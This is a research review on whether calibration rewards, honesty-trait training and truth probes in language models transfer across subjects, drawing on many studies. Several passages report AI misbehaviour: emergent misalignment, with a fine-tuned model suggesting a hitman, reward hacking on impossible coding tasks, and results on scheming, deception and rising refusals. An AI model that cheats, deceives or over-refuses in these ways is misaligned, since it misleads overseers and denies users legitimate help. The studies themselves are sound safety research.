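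Discrimination, which researchers call AUROC, measures that second ability. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 50% means stated confidence is no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, and 100% means every right answer has a higher stated confidence than every wrong one.

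Damani and colleagues report a case in which the model with the lower calibration error had worse discrimination. After training with a plain 1-or-0 reward, their model stated a confidence of 85–100% on everything. It was right 91% of the time on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, so its calibration error there was only 9 points, but its discrimination was 50%. The RLCR model had a calibration error of 30 points because it was too cautious, but its discrimination was 73%. The RLCR model would be more useful to someone deciding which answers to check.

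### Confidence outside the training subject

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B in two separate runs, one on mathematics problems and the other on HotpotQA questions. Each HotpotQA question came with eight paragraphs of text, but two thirds of the questions were missing one or both of the relevant paragraphs, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They then tested both models on other datasets.

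Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA and tested it on medical exam questions (MedQA) and CommonsenseQA.

Two studies trained models on mathematics alone. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, had models state their confidence before reasoning and again after answering. They rewarded the first figure for matching the share of sampled answers to the question that were right, and the second for matching whether the model's own answer was right. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen3-8B with several methods, including RLCR, and tested it on eight datasets outside mathematics, most of them factual questions. They also added a preparatory stage called CalibSFT.

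The table compares each model before and after confidence training. Lower calibration error is better, and higher discrimination is better.

| Study and model | Trained on | Tested on | Calibration error (points) | Discrimination (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, 7B | HotpotQA | Average of six sets | 40 → 21 | 54 → 68 |
| | Mathematics | Average of five sets | 45 → 25 | 53 → 60 |
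| Bani-Harouni and colleagues, 8B | TriviaQA | MedQA | 45 → 11 | 51 → 66 |
| | | CommonsenseQA | 28 → 29 | 54 → 64 |
| Finlay and colleagues, 7B | Mathematics | GPQA | 42 → 9 | 58 → 59 |
| | | TriviaQA | 28 → 8 | 76 → 81 |
| | | SimpleQA | 72 → 30 | 59 → 67 |
| Finlay and colleagues, 30B | Mathematics | GPQA | 25 → 3 | 63 → 73 |
| | | TriviaQA | 30 → 11 | 60 → 86 |
| | | SimpleQA | 89 → 40 | 58 → 67 |
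| Wang and colleagues, RLCR | Mathematics | Average of eight sets | 47 → 31 | 66 → 69 |
| Wang and colleagues, CalibSFT then RLCR | Mathematics | Average of eight sets | 47 → 18 | 66 → 71 |

Calibration error fell in every row except CommonsenseQA, often by half or more. Plain training on mathematics instead raised the error on the same outside tests, from 45 to 49 points in Damani and colleagues' experiment, from 47 to 52 in Wang and colleagues', and from 30 to 42 on TriviaQA for the larger of Finlay and colleagues' models. So mathematics training changes how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy on trivia questions, and the reward determines whether the match improves or worsens.

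Discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, improved less consistently. On GPQA, a set of graduate science questions, the smaller CALIBER model's calibration error fell from 42 points to 9, but its discrimination hardly changed. It had mostly learned to state lower confidence. The larger model's discrimination did improve, especially on TriviaQA.

The per-dataset figures from Damani and colleagues are enough to calculate a transfer ratio for some of these tests. The gain is measured as either a fall in calibration error or a rise in discrimination. The figures in brackets come from training on the same kind of question as the test.

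| Tested on | Trained on | Calibration error | Ratio | Discrimination | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Mathematics | 53 → 18 (3) | 0.70 | 54 → 61 (69) | 0.47 |
| MATH-500 | HotpotQA | 49 → 19 (12) | 0.81 | 59 → 72 (67) | 1.63 |
| GSM8K | HotpotQA | 22 → 20 (12) | 0.20 | 52 → 74 (63) | 2.00 |

Training on HotpotQA improved discrimination in mathematics more than training on mathematics did. The difference exceeds the margin of error on GSM8K but not on MATH-500. The missing paragraphs may have given the model better practice at noticing what information it lacked, and its instructions also asked for a more detailed list of doubts. The low ratio for calibration error on GSM8K probably reflects too much caution, since the model answered 86% of those problems correctly.

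These ratios are higher than most of those for long factual writing, but they come from one small model. HotpotQA is also an imperfect substitute for history, because the model can often find the answer in the paragraphs it is given instead of remembering it.

Results are similar when only the form of the question changes. Bani-Harouni and colleagues took a model trained to rate single answers and had it rate each answer in a list. Its calibration error fell 83% as much as it did with training on lists, while its discrimination rose 47% as much.

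Answer-format errors also lower scores here. One of the mathematics-trained models in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, which had first been trained to imitate written analyses of uncertainty, scored only 43.8% on the outside tests. It often reached the right answer in its reasoning but then put an unrelated number in the answer field. An instruction not to do this raised its score to 49.8%.

### Why models keep stating high confidence

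Before confidence training, the three models that Wang and colleagues examined stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers. Reinforcement learning can reward only the figures a model states, and it pushes the model towards each figure in proportion to how often the model samples it. A model that almost never outputs "20%" will therefore be slow to learn when to use it.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised training before the reinforcement learning. The researchers sample 50 answers to each mathematics problem and give each answer a confidence, which is the average of the share of the 50 that were right and that answer's own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 20 of the 50 are right, a right answer gets 0.7 and a wrong one gets 0.2. They choose examples so that every confidence value appears equally often, and the model learns the reasoning only from the right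 answers.

On its own, this stage cut calibration error outside mathematics from 47 points to 25. It also lowered discrimination from 66% to 61%, so the model was less confident overall, but its confidence was a worse guide to which answers were correct. Adding reinforcement learning raised discrimination to 71% with RLCR and to between 63% and 74% with four other methods.

Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, found that when a model writes its confidence as a number, it ends up giving right and wrong answers the same handful of values, even after training with a calibration reward. They propose instead reading the confidence from the relative probabilities of two reserved tokens. This measure can take any value, and training can adjust it directly.

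Researchers also disagree about whether confidence training makes answers worse. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that improving accuracy conflicts with improving calibration in an overconfident model, because making right answers more probable also tends to raise confidence when it should be falling. The proof for RLCR concerns the best possible result of training, so it doesn't rule out such a conflict during training. Their method, DCPO, applies one reward to the tokens for the reasoning and answer and another to the tokens that state the model's confidence. On five mathematics tests, DCPO averaged 60.8% accuracy, compared with 56.5% for RLCR, with about the same calibration error.

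Wang and colleagues didn't reproduce this advantage. In their experiments, RLCR was slightly more accurate than DCPO in mathematics (65.3% against 64.7%), and the two did about equally well outside mathematics. Ma and colleagues tested their mathematics-trained models only on mathematics, so they didn't measure transfer to other subjects.

There is also little evidence on how these methods compare with rewards for abstaining. Damani and colleagues gave a model half a point for answering "I don't know" during training. Its calibration error on outside tests was 35 points, compared with 21 for the RLCR model. But they had to prevent it from abstaining during the tests to collect confidence figures, so the result doesn't show how well its abstentions carried over.

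### Knowing less and misjudging what one knows

Confidence training hardly changes what a model can recall. The smaller CALIBER model answered about 5% of SimpleQA's questions correctly both before and after training, while its calibration error fell from 72 points to 30. A model that is right about 5% of minor battles and states 5% confidence is well calibrated but recalls very little, so more training text or a search tool would help it. Confidence training would help a model that is right 60% of the time but states 95% confidence, because it recalls far more but is overconfident.

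When asked who won the Jerlov Award, an oceanography prize, in 2018, the RLCR model trained on HotpotQA named the wrong person but gave its answer a confidence of 25%. The model trained with a plain reward also named the wrong person, with a confidence of 100%. A user who ignored answers with confidence below 50% would have been misled only by the second model.

Calibration is hard on obscure subjects because a model has to give lower confidence there than on the subjects it trained on. If training lowers its stated confidence from 95% to 70% on every subject, it will be well calibrated on questions it gets right 70% of the time, but badly overconfident on questions about minor battles, which it gets right far less often. The results on SimpleQA fit this pattern. After mathematics training, the RLCR model answered 12% of the questions correctly with a calibration error of 54 points, so its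 average confidence was probably about 66%. Its calibration error was only 10 points on the easier questions in TriviaQA.

Wang and colleagues tested more directly whether a model lowers its confidence on material it handles badly, by comparing its average confidence with its accuracy across question sets. With RLCR, the correlation was 0.77 across eight mathematics sets and 0.51 across eight outside mathematics. With CalibSFT, the correlations were 0.96 and 0.73. These figures are rough because there were so few sets, but they suggest that a model trained on mathematics can partly recognize which other material is hard for it.

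Even a correct average wouldn't solve the problem for subjects the model barely knows. The larger CALIBER model was right on 57% of TriviaQA and 5% of SimpleQA, with discrimination of 86% and 67%. Suppose its confidence in right and wrong answers follows two bell curves of equal width, and a user sets the threshold just high enough to keep half of the right answers. For every 1,000 questions asked, the user would see about 285 right answers and 30 wrong ones on TriviaQA, compared with about 25 right and 250 wrong on SimpleQA. To avoid false answers on questions like SimpleQA's, the model would have to decline nearly all of them, including most of those it would have gotten right.

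All of these tests used questions with answer keys, and none gave separate results for history or literature. Developers can't use these rewards for judgements without an answer key, such as how warmly critics received a novel, so they have to rely on transfer from questions that have one.

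## Does rewarding honesty as a general trait spread further than rewarding correct facts?

Developers can reward honesty even where no answer key exists. For example, a judge model can mark down an essay about a novel for presenting a guess about what critics thought of it as fact. If such rewards change how a model behaves in general, it might also become more honest on subjects outside the training.

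### Training as the choice of a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains why this might happen. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate many people and fictional characters. Later training selects and refines one character, the Assistant, which answers users. To predict the effect of training a model to give a particular response to a request, Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would respond that way. They expect the training to make the Assistant more like that character in every subject.

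Suppose a developer wants a model to keep its system prompt (instructions that users don't see) private. The developer could train the model to reply that it doesn't know the instructions, or that it can't reveal them. The first reply is untrue, so Marks and colleagues predict that training on it would make the model more likely to lie in other situations.

The hypothesis doesn't predict better recall. Marks and colleagues compare the model to an author whose character says that water boils at 50°C. If the author doesn't know the boiling point, making the character more honest won't correct the mistake.

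### Evidence from training that makes models worse

The idea draws heavily on research into emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to bad behaviour in many other settings. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose solutions contained security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, such as suggesting a hitman to a user who was fed up with her husband. The original model never gave such answers. Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it. The second control supports the character hypothesis, because only the apparent intent behind the code had changed.

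Training on bad advice in one subject can also make a model less honest. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice lowered its score on MASK from 56.3% to 46.2%. MASK tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, regardless of whether those beliefs are accurate.

Researchers disagree about why the effect spreads. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo et al. trained a model to misbehave in only one area by adding a penalty to the training, but found that general misbehaviour fit the training data better and held up better when disturbed. By the same reasoning, a model might learn to be honest in general more easily than to be honest only about medicine.

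Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that training on harmful data does not change a model's whole character. They measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from the harmful training data in the original model's activations. The further away a prompt was, the less harmful the trained model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training data. Changing the training examples from advice to code, or the reverse, cut the effect by about half on average, even though the content stayed the same. When a model was instead told to play an evil character, its answers did not become less harmful with distance. If honesty spreads in the same way as harmfulness, training on medical advice should help more with other requests for advice than with short questions about battles.

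Some reported effects are also fragile. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that differences in response length mostly explained why a few good examples seemed to reverse misalignment almost at once. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) scored eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception and hallucination, and found that models with the same overall rate could show very different mixes of them. Training that makes a model better behaved overall therefore doesn't necessarily make it hallucinate less.

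### OpenAI's experiment with beneficial traits

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, June 2026) tested whether good behaviour spreads as bad behaviour does. The researchers chose 15 traits and 12 domains, and had a language model write conversations that each tested one trait in one domain. Each conversation came with criteria describing a good response and the mistakes to avoid.

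Two of the traits concern honesty most directly. "Truthfulness" means making the strongest claim the evidence supports and no stronger. In a health conversation, that might mean correcting an unsupported medical claim, and in a scientific one, separating what researchers measured from what they assumed. "Metacognitive transparency" means showing assumptions, doubts and corrections so that a person can inspect them. Other traits include openness to correction, planning for risks, fairness, handling conflict calmly and giving useful help in a short answer. The domains include health, law, mathematics, national security, creative writing, and art and music, but not history or literary criticism.

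Jagadeesh and colleagues mixed these conversations into ordinary reinforcement learning data, as 5% of the total. A baseline model started from the same point and trained with the same amount of computing power on the ordinary data alone. On new conversations testing seven of the traits, the model trained on the mixture scored 0.607 and the baseline scored 0.406. On truthfulness alone, they scored 0.542 and 0.371.

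They then ran 53 other tests of safety, honesty and health advice. The trained model did better than the baseline on 44 of them, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant.

Two more runs tested transfer between domains. In one, the 5% contained only health conversations. The resulting model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, with 14 significant improvements and one significant decline. The average gain was 11.3 points. The table shows four of the results as percentages, where higher is better.

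| Test | Baseline | Health-only training |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding misaligned answers | 84.0 | 87.7 (not significant) |
| Questions about the model's own goals and behaviour | 94.0 | 98.3 |
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 13.6 | 40.0 |
| Avoiding deception in written reasoning | 59.5 | 66.3 |

The coding result is the most striking because a conversation about symptoms has little in common with a programming task that a model can pass only by cheating. Such cheating is a form of reward hacking, which means raising a measured reward without doing what it was meant to encourage.

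In the other run, Jagadeesh and colleagues left health and science out of the 5%. The model still improved on tests of health and mental-health advice, some of them graded on criteria written by physicians. The researchers describe the gains as similar to those from training on all 12 domains, which would put the transfer ratio near one. But only part of the comparison model's 5% covered health, so a run devoted to health might have produced larger gains and a lower ratio.

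The rewards mattered more than the conversations. Seven of ten representative tests improved significantly with the trait rewards, but none did when Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the same conversations and rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions instead.

Other attempts to train a good character have had less consistent results. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes training a model on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well. This helped on multiple-choice questions about similar situations, but in more realistic chats and tasks, the model did about as well as one trained on stories of AI systems behaving badly. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), character training made GPT-OSS-20B cheat less on one set of tasks but not on another. Training a model on documents about good behaviour may be less effective than rewarding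 that behaviour, but these experiments differ in too many ways to tell.

### Do the traits go with factual accuracy?

Jagadeesh and colleagues also compared 13 existing OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.5, on 33 tests. The models' trait scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with their scores on OpenAI's internal factuality test, where 1 means that both sets of scores rank the models in the same order. For metacognitive transparency alone, the correlation was 0.93.

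This correlation of 0.85 was the strongest between the trait score and any other test; the average was 0.25. With 13 models, the largest of 32 correlations would often reach about 0.6 by chance, so 0.85 probably reflects a real association. But it doesn't show that training the traits makes a model more factual. OpenAI improved many things between o3 and GPT-5.5, so newer models could score higher on both tests for reasons other than trait training. Jagadeesh and colleagues tried to adjust for general ability using scores in science, mathematics and programming. The average correlation among all the tests then fell from 0.107 to 0.063, though the trait score and factuality both remained part of a shared pattern. The 0.85 correlation was calculated before this adjustment.

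Training experiments are better evidence, but they mostly measured behaviours such as deception, cheating and unsafe advice. The results closest to factual accuracy came from the model trained on all 12 domains, which scored 76.2% on GPQA, the graduate science test, compared with 71.5% for the baseline. It also gained 7.1 points on a programming test, so the science gain may reflect better general performance rather than greater truthfulness.

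### How much of the improvement is honesty?

The trained model also refused more often than the baseline, at 23.9% compared with 13.2% on the alignment tests and 2.7% compared with 1.5% in everyday chats. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore compared the models only on prompts that both answered. The trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests, by an average of 11 points. However, seven of those tests measured the traits it had trained on. Without them, the average gain is about 6 points, and the gain is close to zero on several tests of deception.

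| Test | Refusals, baseline and trained (%) | Score when both answered, baseline and trained (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Deception in written reasoning | 11.5, 17.7 | 61.3, 61.0 |
| Deception in tasks with images | 8.3, 15.9 | 61.7, 62.9 |
| Scheming | 27.3, 37.4 | 54.9, 55.1 |
| Deceptive use of tools | 14.5, 30.6 | 5.0, 12.2 |
| Medical questions | 0.7, 8.5 | 33.8, 41.7 |

On the first three tests, almost any overall gain must come from prompts that at least one of the models refused. Refusing may be the right response to a prompt that invites deception, but it is weak evidence that the model would answer a history question more truthfully. The gain on medical questions is more encouraging because it appears in the answers themselves.

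The rewards also covered all 15 traits at once, so the experiment can't show how much honesty contributed. Rewards for caution or respect for rules could explain why the model cheated less on code. To separate these effects, researchers would have to reward only honesty in one run and only the other traits in another.

Health is also less narrow than it seems, because good medical conversations require a model to admit doubt, correct false beliefs and avoid claims it can't support, skills that are useful in any subject. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may share such features with the training, and they regard this as part of their hypothesis. The run without health conversations has a related weakness, because it left health out of only the special 5%. The ordinary training data could still include it, and OpenAI uses health data at several stages of training. The run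 therefore shows that trait rewards from other subjects can improve health advice, but not that they would help in a subject the model has barely been trained on.

The reported error estimates cover variation among test prompts but not among training runs, so a lucky run could account for some of the differences. OpenAI also built many of the tests and much of the training data, which makes the experiment hard for outsiders to repeat. The average gain was 3.6 points on the 16 tests that used real ChatGPT traffic or similar data and works out to about 11.5 on the other 37, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary use. Jagadeesh and colleagues say in a blog post that the health-only result surprised them and partly inspired the study, so an independent replication would be especially useful.

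### Belief revision spreads much less

*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, November 2026) found much weaker transfer for a reasoning skill. It tested whether models properly reconsider an answer when someone withdraws part of the evidence for it.

In the simplest task, SimplePriority, a model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody has priority, the one with the highest score. Suppose candidates A, B and C score 7, 9 and 5, and B has priority, so the model chooses B. The user then withdraws B's priority, but B is still the right choice because B has the highest score. Ten models answered correctly 46.7% of the time when the answer should have stayed the same and 93.1% of the time when it should have changed. Many models apparently treated the loss of one reason for choosing a candidate as a reason against that candidate.

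The other tasks were bAbI, which asks where a person is after a series of movements, and FOLIO and ProofWriter, which ask whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. Park and colleagues call these tasks domains, but they are reasoning exercises, not subjects such as medicine or history. The prompt contains all the necessary evidence, so none of them tests recall.

They then used supervised training rather than reinforcement learning to teach five models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, to give the correct answer after a withdrawal. The table compares the average gains, in percentage points, from training on each task and from training on SimplePriority. It lists the gain for cases where the answer should stay the same, then the gain for cases where it should change. The two kinds of case are equally common, so the average of the two gains is the gain in overall accuracy, which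 is used to calculate the transfer ratio.

| Tested on | Gain from training on the same task | Gain from training on SimplePriority | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 36.1, 2.3 | 6.0, −3.6 | 0.06 |
| ProofWriter | 53.2, 33.7 | 2.0, 2.6 | 0.05 |
| bAbI | 31.5, 44.7 | 5.8, 5.1 | 0.14 |

Even these small gains may come partly from a greater reluctance to change answers rather than from better reassessment. After training on SimplePriority, Gemma-3-4B improved by 23.4 points on FOLIO when the answer should stay the same but got worse by 12.4 points when it should change.

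Park and colleagues also trained each model on each of the other tasks and tested every combination. Transfer depended on the model, the pair of tasks and which of the two the model was trained on. In cases where the answer should change, training Gemma-3-4B on FOLIO raised its ProofWriter score by 16.0 points, while training it on ProofWriter lowered its FOLIO score by 27.6 points. Park and colleagues conclude that the training didn't establish a general procedure for revising beliefs.

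### Why a disposition might spread when a procedure doesn't

A disposition affects which of several available responses a model gives. Before any honesty training, a model can write "I'm not certain" about a diagnosis, a battle or a novel. Rewarding that kind of response in health conversations can make it more likely, and the model doesn't need a new skill to use it in history.

The steps a model must take to revise a belief depend on the task. In SimplePriority it must compare three scores, while in ProofWriter it must find another chain of facts and rules that leads to the same conclusion. A model that has learned to compare scores has had no practice at finding such a chain. It can also score well on SimplePriority by always choosing the highest score after a withdrawal, a shortcut that doesn't help with logic problems. Marks and colleagues draw a similar distinction, predicting that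 the Assistant's intentions will resemble a person's, while the model's abilities limit how well it carries them out.

This explanation is plausible, but the two studies don't test it directly. Jagadeesh and colleagues used reinforcement learning, realistic conversations and broad marking criteria, while Park and colleagues used supervised training, small models and artificial tasks with one right answer. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap. Neither study compared rewarding a general trait with rewarding correct facts on the same model and the same distant subject, so the evidence that honesty spreads further is indirect.

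Even if honesty spread to every subject, it would still depend on the model's ability to tell a guess from a stored fact.

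## Is there an internal signal of truth that works across subjects?

A model can distinguish a guess from a stored fact only if the two produce different patterns in its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. If true statements produced the same pattern in every subject, rewarding correct mathematics might make the model's answers depend more on that pattern, which would also improve its answers about battles and novels. If each subject had its own pattern, training in mathematics would strengthen only the one for mathematics, and transfer would be partial at best. Researchers can use probes to look for such patterns without changing the model.

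### How to train a probe and test it elsewhere

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) runs 1,594 statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true, through Llama-3.1-8B. At each of the model's 32 layers, the activations at the last token form a list of 4,096 numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by its own weight and adds up the results. A high total predicts that the statement is true. The researchers fit the weights to the labels on 70% of the statements and test the probe on the other 30%. To test transfer, they apply the probe to a different set of statements without changing the weights.

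The weights define a "truth direction" in the space of activations. A simpler method is to subtract the average activations for the false statements from the average for the true ones and use the difference as the weights.

Suppose there were only two numbers instead of 4,096. True statements about geography average (3, 1) and false ones (1, 1), so the geography probe's weights are (2, 0). In history, true statements average (2, 3) and false ones (2, 1). The geography probe gives both history averages a total of 4, so it can't separate them, although a history probe with weights (0, 2) could. The two probes' weights point in directions at right angles to each other, which means they are orthogonal.

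Most studies score probes by AUC, the measure of discrimination from the confidence experiments, which runs from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as chance. An AUC of 0.9 means that when a true statement is paired with a false one, the true one gets the higher total nine times out of ten. Below 0.5, the probe tends to rank false statements higher. AUC differs from the share of statements that the probe classifies correctly. If the totals for true and false statements follow bell curves of equal width, and the two kinds of statement are equally common, an AUC of 0.9 corresponds to about 82% correct and an AUC of 0.7 to about 64%.

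### Early evidence for and against a general signal

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) found truth directions without using labels. A statement and its negation must have opposite truth values, so they searched for a direction that classifies one as true and the other as false. Across six models and ten question sets, this method answered yes-or-no questions 4% more accurately on average than the models did when asked directly. It stayed accurate even when the researchers prompted the models to give wrong answers.

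In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used statements labelled true or false and concluded that sufficiently large models represent truth linearly, so a weighted sum of a model's internal activations can distinguish true statements from false ones. They found that sums fitted to one topic or sentence structure also worked on others, though they tested only plain factual statements.

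Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest how an internal signal of truth could arise. If true statements tend to appear near other true statements, a model that separates true from false can better predict what comes next. A one-layer model they trained on text with this property first memorized individual facts and only later learned to separate true statements from false ones. Such a signal would help with text on any subject, but results from a toy model can't show that large models use the same signal across subjects.

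Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found a much less general signal. They trained probes to predict whether four models' answers were right on ten datasets, including trivia, mathematics, common-sense reasoning and film reviews. Within a dataset, the probes worked best on the activations at the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On TriviaQA, a probe for one version of Mistral-7B had an AUC of 0.85 at the answer and 0.71 at the last token.

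When Orgad and colleagues applied the probes to other datasets, most AUC scores stayed above 0.5. But they counted a reversed ranking as a success, so an AUC of 0.3 became 0.7. A simple measure based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens did about as well as the probes in most cases. The probes beat that measure mainly between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling trivia and recalling who played a film role. This fits the subject-by-subject hypothesis better, although the probes' advantage depended on shared skills rather than shared subjects.

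### Does training on several datasets restore transfer?

*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. The researchers gave the models right and wrong answers to read instead of having them write their own. Probes reached AUCs of 0.80–0.97 on TruthfulQA questions they hadn't been trained on. They did best when the researchers compressed the activations to between two and eight dimensions, and got worse with more.

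For eight of the models, they then tested transfer to SciQ (science questions), CommonsenseQA and FEVER (factual claims to verify). They trained one probe only on TruthfulQA and another on three datasets that never included the one being tested. The table gives average AUCs on the three target datasets. The ratios divide each probe's gain over chance by the gain from training on the target dataset itself. The ratios are approximate because the probes in the second column used eight combined numbers and the others used five.

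| Model | Trained on the target | TruthfulQA only | Ratio | Three other datasets | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| GPT-2-Medium | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| GPT-2-Large | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
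| Qwen2-7B | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.91 | 0.39 | −0.26 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

Joint training helped the five newer models greatly and the GPT-2 models hardly at all. The newer models are both larger and trained to follow instructions, so either difference could be responsible. The single-dataset scores are also uncertain, because an appendix to the same study gives figures that average 0.65 for Qwen2-1.5B instead of 0.53. Joint training still scores much higher for that model.

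The averages leave out HaluEval, where probes trained on TruthfulQA scored only 0.18–0.47. Cho and colleagues point out that a probe trained on HaluEval itself reaches about 0.99, so the dataset contains a signal that a probe can read. But even with the smallest GPT-2, a probe reached 0.98 on HaluEval, compared with 0.58 on SciQ. A model that weak probably can't recognize nearly every false answer, so the HaluEval probes may be detecting how the false answers are written.

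TruthfulQA is also an unusual dataset to train on, because its questions target popular misconceptions. On the other three datasets, Qwen2-7B's own estimate of whether an answer was right, measured by its probability of saying "yes", had an AUC of 0.93–0.95, about as good as a probe's. On TruthfulQA, the AUC fell to 0.48. Joint training therefore added both variety and ordinary questions more like those in the test. Training a probe on SciQ alone and testing it on CommonsenseQA would help separate the two effects.

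An earlier experiment gives better evidence that varied training data helps. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained a probe for Llama-2-7B on TruthfulQA. It was 82% accurate on that dataset but 54% accurate on eight others. They then trained probes on 41 datasets from 14 kinds of task and tested them on three other kinds: question answering, summarization and sentence completion. Accuracy rose to about 70%, compared with 79% when the training also included the test datasets. Accuracy generally increased with the number of training tasks, while ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. The tests varied the task more than the subject.

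Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, found no such recovery. They trained probes on Qwen2.5-7B's own answers to questions from seven datasets. Probes trained on TriviaQA, Natural Questions or SimpleQA also worked on the other two, while those trained on biology or mathematics worked poorly on other datasets. Training on six datasets still left a substantial drop on the seventh. The error rate on an unfamiliar dataset was also hard to predict. The probes classified 34% of wrong answers as correct on average, but at least 69% in the worst fifth of cases.

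Several differences could explain the disagreement. Azizian and colleagues included mathematics, used fewer datasets than Liu and colleagues, and tested the model's own answers. They also kept all the activations, which may have let the probes learn features peculiar to each dataset. When Cho and colleagues compressed Qwen2-7B's activations from 3,584 numbers to five, the AUC on SciQ of a probe trained on TruthfulQA rose from 0.50 to 0.64.

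### From science and arithmetic to history and fiction

In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) averaged the difference in activations between right and wrong answers to 50 school science questions. They then used the average as a direction for choosing answers to other multiple-choice questions, including a history test. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with choosing the model's most probable answer.

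| Tested on | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World history | +13.5 | +22.4 | +6.8 |
| Biology | +20.4 | +19.7 | +5.0 |
| Chemistry | +4.9 | +8.4 | −4.4 |
| TruthfulQA | +4.8 | +12.9 | +8.6 |
| HellaSwag (completing a passage) | −11.0 | −16.7 | −26.7 |

Scores rose more in history than in chemistry in all three models, although chemistry is much closer to the training questions. The large losses were on HellaSwag, which tests choosing a plausible continuation rather than a correct fact. A direction from TruthfulQA raised TruthfulQA scores by 38 to 45 points, so the science direction captured only part of what a probe could detect.

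The science direction failed when a model had to write its own answers. Armstrong and colleagues used it to choose among five answers to each TriviaQA question, and accuracy went from 36.0% to 35.3%. Choosing a correct answer whenever there was one would have reached 46.7%. They attribute the failure to the different form of the answers. Their paper also appears under the title *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, so they may have since revised its more optimistic claims.

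*CLUE* (2025) tested a method that compares a model's activations with those from earlier right and wrong solutions. On a mixture of questions from physics, law, finance and the humanities, the method classified about 60% of answers correctly as right or wrong. The earlier solutions came from the same mixture and the humanities had no separate score, so this doesn't test whether the method transfers from one subject to another.

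Poulis and colleagues found that the number of steps needed to check a statement can matter more than its subject. A probe trained on simple sums, such as 37 + 15 = 52, separated true from false statements about cities with an average AUC of 0.96, but did much worse on sums with two or three operations. A probe trained on statements about how many of two listed cities are in a given country scored only 0.57 on lists of five cities, while one trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. Mathematics and geography can share a signal when the model only has to recognize a simple statement as true. Questions that combine many facts, such as how critics received a novel, may not produce a signal that a probe can read in the same way.

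How well a probe transfers can also depend on the kind of truth. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues trained probes for Llama-3.3-70B on definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, ethical conduct and facts about fictional worlds, such as Frodo carrying the One Ring to Mordor. A probe trained on any of these worked well on the others. But the probes scored only about 0.55 at detecting sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with a user.

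A single probe trained on every kind of data, including the sycophantic lies, performed well on all of them. Ying and colleagues take this as evidence that general truth directions exist alongside narrower ones. This evidence is weaker than a test on an unseen dataset because a probe can combine separate signals, as in the example with two numbers. Adding the geography weights (2, 0) to the history weights (0, 2) gives (2, 2), which separates true from false in both subjects even though they share no signal. The combined probe would fail on a third subject that depended on a third number. Azizian and colleagues found that adding up separately trained probes worked about as well as training one probe on all seven datasets.

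### Does training act on the signal that a probe reads?

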